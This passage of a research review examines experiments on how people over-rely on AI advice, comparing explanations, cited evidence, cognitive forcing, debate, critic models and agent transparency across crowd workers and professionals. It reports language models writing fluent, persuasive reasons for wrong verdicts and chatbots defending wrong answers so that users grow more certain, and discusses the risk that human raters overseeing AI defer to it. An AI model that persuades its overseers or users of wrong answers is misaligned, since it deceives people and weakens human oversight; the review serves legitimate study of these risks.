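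The 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave estimates of how each suggested replacement would change the carbohydrate and flavour. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so a participant could in principle find the error by comparing the list with the photograph of the meal.

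Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain. The others had one of three forcing designs: they had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation | Explanation with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
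| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **Correct on meals where the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Correct on all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, with no significant difference between the three designs. This is one of the clearest results in favour of any questioning tool. But people with no AI got 49 per cent of the same meals right, compared with 27 per cent for those who had the AI and the forcing. Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost because of the wrong advice.

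Accuracy across all meals barely changed. Since forcing improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, it must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants answered correctly on about 72 per cent of meals with a plain explanation and about 67 per cent with forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues also read the results as a drop in reliance on both right and wrong advice.

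So participants rejected about 16 percentage points more of the wrong advice and about 5 points more of the right advice. They were somewhat better at telling the two apart, but also somewhat more doubtful of the advice in general. The two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out because the AI was right three times in four. If it had been right nine times in ten and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered their accuracy from about 66 to 63 per cent.

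The effect is also weaker by a stricter measure. When Buçinca and colleagues counted the choice of replacement as well, overreliance was 30 per cent with plain explanations and 26 per cent with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance.

On average, participants in the study didn't dislike forcing very much. They rated it as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64, but the differences in trust and preference were small enough to be due to chance. The study is often cited for showing that people dislike the tools that help them. The stronger evidence for that claim is that, on meals where the AI was wrong, participants who did better tended to report less trust in the system and less wish to use it. This might mean that effective designs are unpleasant, but it might equally mean that people who caught the AI's mistakes reasonably concluded that it was not very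 good.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit varied with "need for cognition", a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among participants above the median, forcing cut overreliance from 77 to 57 per cent. Among those below it, overreliance fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Forcing seems to mainly help people who already enjoy effortful thinking, and Buçinca and colleagues warn that it could widen existing differences.

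The gap looks smaller in the other figures. On meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct choices of ingredient from 8 to 29 per cent in the first group and from 9 to 26 per cent in the second. People with a lower need for cognition had followed the wrong advice less often to begin with, but only because they more often chose a different wrong ingredient. The gains differed mainly on the full task, where correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent in one group and from 3 to 6 per cent in the other. The people who gained more also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

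Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This supports Buçinca and colleagues' concern about unequal benefits and shows that forcing does not reliably carry over from judgements about meals to harder ones. People who have to think first but have little basis for a judgement may be no better able to resist the AI's recommendation.

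Partial explanations are a gentler way to make people think. They show some of the steps towards an answer and leave the person to work out the rest. In research that *AI Watchdog* also cites, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions worked better. We would expect this from the maze experiments, because if a full solution lets people see the mistake, leaving out some steps may remove the one that contains it.

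### Tests of evaluative AI

Evaluative AI has been tested twice, with encouraging results the first time and disappointing results the second. In the first test, Le and colleagues asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high, using six facts about each house. Participants who saw evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who got a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. They underrelied on the AI slightly more than those who got a recommendation. According to Kornowicz, who ran the second test, participants in the first test took no longer to make these better decisions.

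Kornowicz's 375 participants, all in Germany, estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Participants could see 20 facts about each person, such as their age and whether they had a degree. To raise the stakes, the study offered an unusually large bonus of up to £6.

The results use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). If someone gives an 80 per cent chance that a person earns more than the median, and the person does, that answer scores 0.04 (0.2²). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25.

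| What participants saw | Average Brier score | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation only** | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| **Evidence only** | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| **No AI** | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| **Recommendation and evidence** | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| **Evaluative AI (evidence on request)** | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The differences in score could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI makes decisions worse. Each participant judged only four people, which makes the scores noisy, and Kornowicz chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect. But evaluative AI came last and took 11 seconds longer per decision than a bare recommendation, so it needs more support than this experiment provides.

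One possible reason is that people didn't think much about the evidence. About 63 per cent opened both sides of it for every decision, usually within a few seconds of each other. When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those without an AI mentioned about three of the 20 facts on average, whereas those using evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. The second group may have relied on the AI's lists instead of examining the case themselves, which is the opposite of what Miller intended. Or they may have written less about the facts because they also had the AI to write about.

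The two results could both be right because the experiments differed. Le and colleagues used fewer facts and showed some of the evidence from the start, while Kornowicz's participants had to request all of it. Kornowicz's model, with a score of 0.178, was also only slightly better than the people it advised, so even perfect use of its evidence might not have helped much. Neither experiment tested the approach on the specialists Miller had in mind.

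### Stakes, expertise and time

A common objection to crowd experiments is that people would be more careful if the decision mattered. Larger bonuses did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments, but Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite in a study of 52 people who diagnosed an invented bone disease in creatures made of blocks. The AI was right in 28 of 40 cases and gave no explanations.

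Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and offered a £1.50 bonus for reasonable accuracy. He told the other group that the disease was life-threatening and offered £4.50 for meeting a higher standard. The second group took longer over each decision and accepted more wrong advice, and was no more accurate overall.

The difference from the maze results makes sense if checking helps only when it can reveal the error. A person who studies a highlighted path for long enough will find the wall it crosses, but someone who studies an ambiguous picture may only become less sure. Johnson suggests that people under pressure then defer to the AI. Under the cost-benefit model, a higher reward for being right gives people little extra reason to check if the check is unlikely to work.

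Johnson's result needs repeating on a larger sample. Both groups gave the task a median importance score of five out of five, so the framing may not have changed how much they cared. The estimates suggest that people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI disagreed if the stakes were low, but that extra time made almost no difference if the stakes were high. Johnson describes a stronger effect, in which people under higher stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took.

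Bonuses in online experiments can't reproduce the consequences of a real mistake. A participant who accepts a wrong answer loses a few cents or pounds, whereas a nurse might harm a patient or have to explain to a manager why she ignored an alert. Online experiments include neither the risk of harm, which can make a nurse more likely to question the AI, nor the need to justify ignoring an alert, which can make her less likely to question it.

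Lay participants also lack the knowledge that would let an expert spot a bad explanation. Hart recognised the importance of a dialysis catheter because he was a nurse, and crowd workers have no equivalent advantage with beer reviews. The experiments could therefore underestimate the benefit of explanations. In other ways they probably overestimate it, because they left out many recruits, while a hospital's figures would include its tired and distracted staff. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, and only 35 per cent of the people Bansal and colleagues recruited for the law questions passed the screening and finished the task.

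The AI's error rate in these experiments ranged from 16 per cent for the reviews to 42 per cent for the birds, so participants had frequent reminders that it could fail. Today's systems are much more accurate on many tasks, and these studies from 2020 and 2021 provide little evidence about how well people stay alert when they go weeks without seeing an error.

Most of the sessions with reported times lasted between 13 and 20 minutes. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants assigned to wait 30 seconds for advice did so 13 times, including once for a practice question. A caseworker using the same tool might wait that long several thousand times a year, and could easily learn to use the time for other work.

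## Experiments with language-model assistants

Most participants in the experiments above saw explanations in the form of highlighted words, a list of numbers or a path through a maze. Language models now explain most of their answers by default, and they do so in prose. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim is true, for example, usually gets a verdict followed by a paragraph of reasons. The model can write these reasons about as fluently for a wrong verdict as for a right one.

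### Reasons for wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers in five groups of 16 each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims were hard because other people had written them to fool readers. The assistant was GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. It produced a verdict and a short justification for each claim from ten paragraphs that a search system had found on Wikipedia, and its verdicts were correct for 78 per cent of the claims.

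| What participants saw | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim only** | 61% | 49% |
| **Model's verdict and reasons** | 87% | 35% |
| **Wikipedia paragraphs** | 79% | 54% |
| **Paragraphs, verdict and reasons** | 87% | 43% |
| **Model's arguments for both sides** | 73% | 56% |

When the model was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed much difference.

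Overall accuracy does not show this. People were right 74 per cent of the time with the model's reasons, 73 per cent with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 59 per cent unaided. The reasons were also quicker to use, at about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. A manager who saw only these totals would reasonably choose the reasons.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger model, GPT-4o. Their 308 participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an assistant called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong by design. Some answers included an explanation, some had links to three web pages, and some had both.

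| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| **Answer and explanation** | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| **Answer and sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| **Answer, explanation and sources** | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to be more believable. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but the comparisons between rows are still informative.

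Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer, explanations of right and wrong answers scored almost the same (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7). Explanations also made participants less inclined to ask questions, the opposite of what a questioning tool is supposed to do. After a wrong answer with no explanation, 65 per cent of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. With an explanation, only 28 per cent did.

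People sometimes caught a wrong explanation, often because it contradicted itself. One true claim in Si and colleagues' experiment was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The model labelled the claim false, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave in a Bronx cemetery. Contradictions like this accounted for about 41 per cent of the cases in which people overcame a wrong explanation.

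In Kim and colleagues' study, three of GPT-4o's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the consistent ones. GPT-4o produced the contradictions without being told to, so those three questions may also have been easier for other reasons.

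### Evidence without an argument

In Kim and colleagues' study, sources had a different effect from explanations. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links to sources cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by six, which is the pattern a good questioning tool should produce.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the links. Even those who clicked gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time, although the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

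Links can also reassure people who don't read them. Participants who saw a wrong answer with links were more confident in their own answer (5.43 out of 7) than those who saw it without links (4.92). Some participants said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants each judged eight claims from professional fact-checking websites, using verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights. Two evidence documents were in boxes in the same window, and one click opened them. This time 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit model predicts this kind of change, since a box on the screen takes less effort to check than an outside website.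 The task may have mattered too, because fact-checking encourages people to look at evidence more than trivia questions do.

Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group saw written reasons for the verdict, another saw written reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

| What participants saw | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
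|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict and certainty only** | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| **Reasons for the verdict** | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| **Reasons for the uncertainty** | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts. Their sensitivity (d′), calculated with the signal detection formula given earlier, was also almost the same, at 0.98, 0.98 and 1.03. Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations need not cause overreliance if people can also see the evidence. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the result was due to it. "Do more research" was also an easy option to choose because nobody had to do the research, whereas it would take up a fact-checker's time on a deadline.

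The last column of the table shows a more worrying result for explanations. People who saw written reasons were much less likely to read all the evidence, presumably because the reasons seemed to summarise it. This is harmful only if the summary is inaccurate, because the operator has then skipped the only thing that would reveal the error.

In a pilot version of the task, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. Participants read the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them consider its verdict. Good evidence can apparently lead people to give an AI's opinion little weight.

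The correlation between trust and reliance given earlier, from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, comes from this same experiment, so it is not separate evidence. Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, but both relationships were weak.

### Help for people who check AI output

AI companies pay people to rate their models' answers and use the ratings to train and test the models. These raters count as operators if an AI assistant advises them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who gets an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having a person check.

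*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, tested this with crowd workers who rated the accuracy of sentences from real Gemini answers. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the company had trained for fact-checking. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7 per cent of all 1,918 sentences, while individual raters without help averaged 75.1 per cent.

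Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On 280 sentences, no more than 62 per cent of the runs agreed. The assistant was right about only 60.5 per cent of these, and people did better. The researchers therefore let the assistant decide the other sentences and studied how to help people with these 280. They compared nine forms of help with no help, using about 72 raters for each.

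Only one form significantly improved accuracy. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, without the assistant's reasons or verdict, were right 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for raters with no help. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised their accuracy from 71 to 79 per cent. When it was wrong, they scored 64 per cent with the evidence and 61.5 per cent without it. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the evidence did harm.

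Adding the assistant's reasons and verdict made raters more accurate when the assistant was right (86 per cent) but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The averages imply that they got about 45 per cent of those sentences right, compared with the 61.5 per cent they would have managed alone. Their accuracy fell despite on-screen warnings that the verdict might be incorrect and a bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80 per cent accuracy.

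The three studies used different tasks, but the sensitivity formula puts their results on one scale. In the table, any judgement that matched the model's verdict counts as acceptance, even if participants never saw the verdict.

| Sensitivity (d′) | No help or answer only | Reasons and verdict | Evidence without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Si and colleagues (GPT-3.5)** | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| **Kim and colleagues (GPT-4o)** | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
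| **Jain and colleagues (Gemini 1.5 Pro)** | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.18 |

In all three studies, showing evidence without reasons worked best, though participants in Kim and colleagues' study still saw the answer itself. Giving reasons also worked slightly better than giving nothing. Reasons seem to help people a little to tell right answers from wrong ones, but also to make them accept many more answers of both kinds.

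These are rough calculations from group averages, and the advantage of evidence over reasons is uncertain in some studies. For example, Jain and colleagues' evidence group was not significantly more accurate overall than the group that also saw the reasons and verdict. The difference in which mistakes people made was clearer.

The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool averaged 82.7 per cent accuracy on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1 per cent. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference on the 280 difficult sentences, and showing them the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were with no help.

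In the study's headline result, the assistant decided the sentences it was confident about, and a majority vote of raters decided the rest. This gave 89.3 per cent accuracy with unaided raters and 91.3 per cent with raters who had the evidence. Both figures were higher than the assistant's accuracy alone, a rare example of complementary performance when the AI is better than the people. But the raters with evidence included people who had taken part before, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Practised raters without any help later reached 90.3 per cent, so perhaps half of the two-point improvement came from practice.

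### Asking the assistant questions

A conversation might do better than a fixed paragraph, because people can ask about whatever they doubt. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from a prediction model that was right 70 per cent of the time, and could then change their answer.

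One group saw only the recommendation. Four other groups could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals. The first of these used a dashboard with tabs, and the second used a chat with scripted questions. The third used a version of the scripted chat, based on Miller's evaluative AI, that steered the conversation towards the facts the participant had relied on. The fourth could type any question, and GPT-4 chose and worded the explanation.

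| Interface | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation only** | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| **Dashboard** | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| **Scripted chat** | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| **Scripted chat about the person's own reasons** | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| **Chat with GPT-4** | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

People who chatted with GPT-4 spent nearly three times as long as those who saw only the recommendation, and then abandoned their own correct answer almost every time the model disagreed. They were also worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which facts had led to the recommendation. Accuracy was between 62 and 67 per cent in every group, with no significant differences, and below the 70 per cent they would have reached by accepting every recommendation.

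He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. The length of the sessions is consistent with this, since spending an hour asking about a recommendation probably feels like careful checking, even though none of the explanations could show whether the applicant would repay the loan.

The exact figures are uncertain. Each person saw ten applicants and received about three wrong recommendations from the model, and only those where the person had started with the right answer counted towards the middle column. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the rest of the study. Still, all four interfaces with explanations did significantly worse on this measure than the recommendation alone, and noise is unlikely to explain that.

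Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they watched 16 people use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) freely. The first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. The researchers then suggested prompts for challenging the chatbot, such as asking why its answer might be wrong, and had people try the same questions again. In 47 attempts, people changed their answer three times, always from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight. When a chatbot defends its answer after a challenge, it can make people more certain of that answer without giving them any new reason to believe it.

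### Arguments on both sides

One-sided explanations can persuade people of wrong answers, and an obvious remedy is to show them the other side too. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 argue for and against each claim. When the model's one-sided verdict was wrong, participants judged 56 per cent of the claims correctly with both arguments, compared with 35 per cent with the one-sided explanation. When the verdict was right, showing both arguments lowered accuracy from 87 to 73 per cent.

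Sensitivity, calculated by the formula, was hardly any better, at 0.76 compared with 0.74. Showing both sides stopped people from following wrong verdicts largely because it gave them no verdict to follow. People shown both sides also did no better than people who only read the Wikipedia paragraphs.

Some of the arguments show why. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, when he ranks fifth. The model wrote that he ranks third, citing Wikipedia, when asked to support the claim, and that he ranks fifth when asked to refute it. A reader who doesn't know baseball can't tell which of these confident statements is correct.

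In other cases the model argued the false side so badly that it revealed the correct answer. For example, it tried to refute a claim that Neptune has "more than 13 moons" by pointing out that Neptune has 14. In about 27 per cent of the explanations they gave for their decisions, participants said that both sides supported the same answer.

Jain and colleagues included a similar one-round debate in their experiment. Raters saw two complete cases from Gemini 1.5 Pro, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Their accuracy was 64.9 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent for raters with no help. That difference could be due to chance, but raters did significantly worse with the debate than with the evidence alone. The debate didn't increase overreliance or help when the assistant was right, so raters may have ignored it, possibly because it contained twice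 as much text as the next longest form of help and the model hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

An earlier result was much more encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about a text they couldn't read, while two GPT-4-generation language models that could read it argued for different answers. People were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who had no debate.

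The most likely reason for the difference is how much the judge could find out alone. Jain and colleagues note that debate has helped when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, and has brought little benefit otherwise. In 2022, for example, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one nor two rounds of debate helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. The raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment could search the web, so they could look up most of what the debaters could tell them.

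Many operators fall somewhere in between. A caseworker could in principle read all 400 pages of a family's file but often has time for only 20, so a debate that quoted from the other 380 might help. A debate would be less useful to Hart, who could see a catheter that the AI system had apparently not taken into account.

The evidence on AI critics is also mixed. McAleese and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in computer code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform it. The teams did report fewer non-existent bugs than CriticGPT alone. People therefore helped to reduce false reports, which is useful but different from catching errors that the AI missed.

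Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, added a language-model critic to group discussions. They put 350 people into 120 groups, mostly of three, to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A separate prediction model made a recommendation for each defendant. The researchers deliberately excluded Black defendants with relatively few prior crimes from that model's training data, and its recommendations for such defendants in the experiment were right only 37.5 per cent of the time.

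An experiment tested four versions of a devil's advocate that used GPT-3.5-turbo. Each version argued against either the prediction model or the majority of the group, and either posted three criticisms at the start of the discussion or kept replying during it. Only the version that argued against the prediction model and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate.

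This is weaker support than it sounds. The improvement was about an eighth of a standard deviation and only just significant (p = 0.047), and it was the best of four comparisons. It came mainly from the kinds of defendants the model had seen in training, so it did little to address the flaw the researchers had built in. Chiang and colleagues also found no clear change in how often groups followed wrong recommendations.

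The version that posted criticisms only at the start may even have made groups follow correct recommendations more often, though this result was not quite statistically significant. Weak objections could explain this, since seeing a poor argument against a recommendation is a fair reason to trust the recommendation more.

People in the groups that did best rated their own performance lowest. Similarly, Buçinca and colleagues found that, with cognitive forcing, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like the system less. Constant objections might slightly improve people's decisions but make them feel less competent, which would make such a tool hard to sell.

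### Stronger models

All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024. Warren and colleagues' experiment is recent, but they chose a small model they could run themselves.

Which tool works better depends on how accurate the model is. If the people in Si and colleagues' experiment had behaved the same way with a model that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would have been right about 84 per cent of the time with the model's reasons and 78 per cent with the Wikipedia paragraphs. People do better with reasons whenever the model is right more than about 70 per cent of the time, because the extra right answers they accept outnumber the extra wrong ones. With reasons, they would still accept 65 per cent of the more accurate model's errors, and they would be right more often than with either tool if they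 accepted every verdict.

The remaining errors would probably also be harder to spot. Participants relied heavily on obvious contradictions to notice mistakes, such as when the model disputed "more than 13 moons" by counting 14, or contradicted itself about a judge's grave. Stronger models make fewer mistakes of this kind. If their wrong explanations are consistent and well written, people judging similar claims today may fall below the 35 per cent accuracy that participants managed when GPT-3.5 was wrong.

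The results for evidence should hold up better, because a quotation from a laboratory report is equally easy to check whichever model found it. Stronger models should also find better evidence. In Si and colleagues' study, the search missed some necessary passages for nearly a fifth of the claims, and people were less accurate on those claims. But a more capable model could choose accurate quotations that support a wrong answer. Warren and colleagues warn that selective evidence could be very persuasive, especially when the documents are too long to read in full.

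Debate is the hardest to predict. The disappointing results come from models that argued the false side clumsily or had no training in debate, and Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive helped judges reach the right answer. Stronger models might therefore make debate work better, but they would also argue the false side better, so the judge would lose the clue that one side was struggling to make its case.

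## Studies of trained professionals

If questioning tools reduce overreliance less than hoped in online experiments mainly because lay people can't judge explanations, the tools should help professionals more. Researchers have tested this with pilots, ship navigators and air traffic controllers in simulators, and with clinicians on realistic patient cases.

### Agent transparency

The most encouraging results come from military research on agent transparency, which means showing an operator what an automated agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. In 2014 Chen and colleagues divided this information into three levels. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, describes the levels and gives examples of what people saw in experiments.

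| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The agent's goal, status and proposed action | Search this sector with the friendly boat |
| **2** | The agent's reasons | This vehicle is faster and better suited to the conditions |
| **3** | Predicted results and uncertainty | Fog may affect the vehicle's speed, but it is unclear how much |

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the levels on people playing operators who command several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative. In three of every eight missions, outside information such as intelligence or the commander's intentions made the preferred plan wrong.

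Each participant completed eight missions at each level of transparency. According to Bhaskara's figures, they accepted about 76 per cent of correct recommendations when they saw only the plan, 87 per cent when they also saw the reasons, and 89 per cent when they saw the uncertainty as well. Overall performance, which also depended on rejecting wrong plans, improved with transparency, and so did trust. Neither response time nor workload increased.

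This is close to the benefit described in the OECD's sentence. It also fits the theory, because participants had information that could expose an error. Before each mission they received four messages, two of them relevant. Anyone who had read the messages and could see the agent's reasons had a chance to notice that the agent had left one out of account.

More information does not always help. In another experiment that Bhaskara describes, by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested changes of route. Some saw only the suggestion, some also saw the reason (dense fog in the area, for example), and some saw both and the time when the agent had received the report. Participants who saw the time made no better use of the suggestions than those who saw only the reason, even though old data can mislead, as when a fourteen-hour-old reading helped to trigger the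 false sepsis alert in the earlier example. Wright and colleagues thought the time had made the situation more ambiguous. Someone who knows that a report is an hour old still doesn't know whether the fog has cleared. In two of the five studies in the review, additional information made some aspect of performance worse.

### More right advice accepted, but no more errors caught

A later experiment with unmanned vehicles, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), counted right and wrong advice separately. Its 131 participants were undergraduates, and each completed 200 missions. In each mission they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, and the advice they received was right 75 per cent of the time.

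Half of the missions included a detailed display with bar graphs showing which conditions, such as rain, the system had counted for each vehicle and how much each one counted. If the system had overlooked rain in a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not above the bar. Participants could find such errors by comparing the map with the graph.

With the detailed display, participants accepted more of the right advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice. They also trusted the system more and became more inclined to agree with it.

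Sensitivity (d′), the signal detection measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, still improved in the experiment. But sensitivity can improve without any reduction in overreliance. Suppose an operator rejects 60 per cent of wrong answers with or without a new display, but the display cuts the share of right answers they reject from 20 to 10 per cent. Their d′ rises from 1.10 to 1.53, yet they catch as many errors as before. The display reduces underreliance, which is a real improvement but not the one the OECD describes.

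Several earlier experiments with similar tasks found the same bias towards agreement. In one, from 2021, transparency even reduced the share of wrong advice that participants rejected. One exception is an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, in which transparency helped participants reject wrong advice if they had been told the system was less reliable, but not if they had been told it was highly reliable. The cost-benefit model predicts this difference.

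Reviews of this research generally conclude that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. The 2024 experiment shows that this can happen without any reduction in overreliance.

### From students to professionals

Experiments with experts in more realistic simulators have generally found benefits too. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies of nuclear plant control and ship navigation. In the navigation study, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on the same kind of system, found that transparency affected navigators' situation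 awareness and performance, but not their mental workload.

A navigator supervising a system has to interpret its plan correctly to judge it. But the apartment-price experiments showed that people can understand a model better and still miss its errors, so a test of overreliance has to include wrong advice that the navigator can accept.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots automated advice about ice forming on the aircraft in flight, along with a graph of the system's changing confidence in that advice. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. Many of them rejected all advice that came with low confidence.

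That strategy worked because low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time. The students in the 2024 experiment also rejected more advice when the system was less confident, but that advice was still right 60 per cent of the time. They therefore caught more errors but also rejected more correct advice, with no net benefit. The different results may have little to do with the pilots' expertise. A confidence display is most useful when low-confidence advice is probably wrong, but few organisations would want to buy a system that often gives such advice.

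### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers sometimes challenged an AI more when they could see more of what it was trying to do. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations for the European research project MAHALO. The participants were 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden with between four and 36 years of experience.

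In each simulation, two aircraft were on course to meet, and the AI advised the controller to turn one of them. The controller could accept the advice or change it. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. A more detailed one added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The most detailed also explained the advice in words and gave the distance that the turn was meant to keep between the aircraft.

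The researchers expected controllers to respond more favourably to advice with more explanation. They found no significant overall effect, and responses tended to be less favourable with more explanation. They explain this by saying that controllers could compare the stated distance between aircraft with their own preference. In one Italian scenario with the most detailed display, controllers who usually kept aircraft about as far apart as the AI did typically left its distance unchanged. Those who preferred a different distance typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

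This is the opposite of the prediction on the OECD's AI website that people who understand a system's logic are more likely to follow it. Westin and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't aim for acceptance, because understanding a solution may give a controller good reason to refuse it.

This is still weak evidence about overreliance. The researchers didn't plant wrong advice, and a controller who widens a gap of 7.7 miles hasn't necessarily corrected an error. The comparison between the two groups of controllers was also one of many comparisons, and each group had only nine people in Italy and seven in Sweden.

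The controllers' preferences were also hard to determine. One version of the AI imitated each controller's past decisions, but most controllers had solved the same conflict in different ways at different times. In one scenario, they rated the imitation as less like their own solution than advice from a version that ignored their preferences. An operator's disagreement with an explained recommendation may reflect habit, expert judgement or just that day's choice. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, a summary from the EU's research information service, reports that controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to accept every solution without inspecting it first. This caution is sensible, but it doesn't show how well they would inspect the solutions.

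### Pilots choosing where to land

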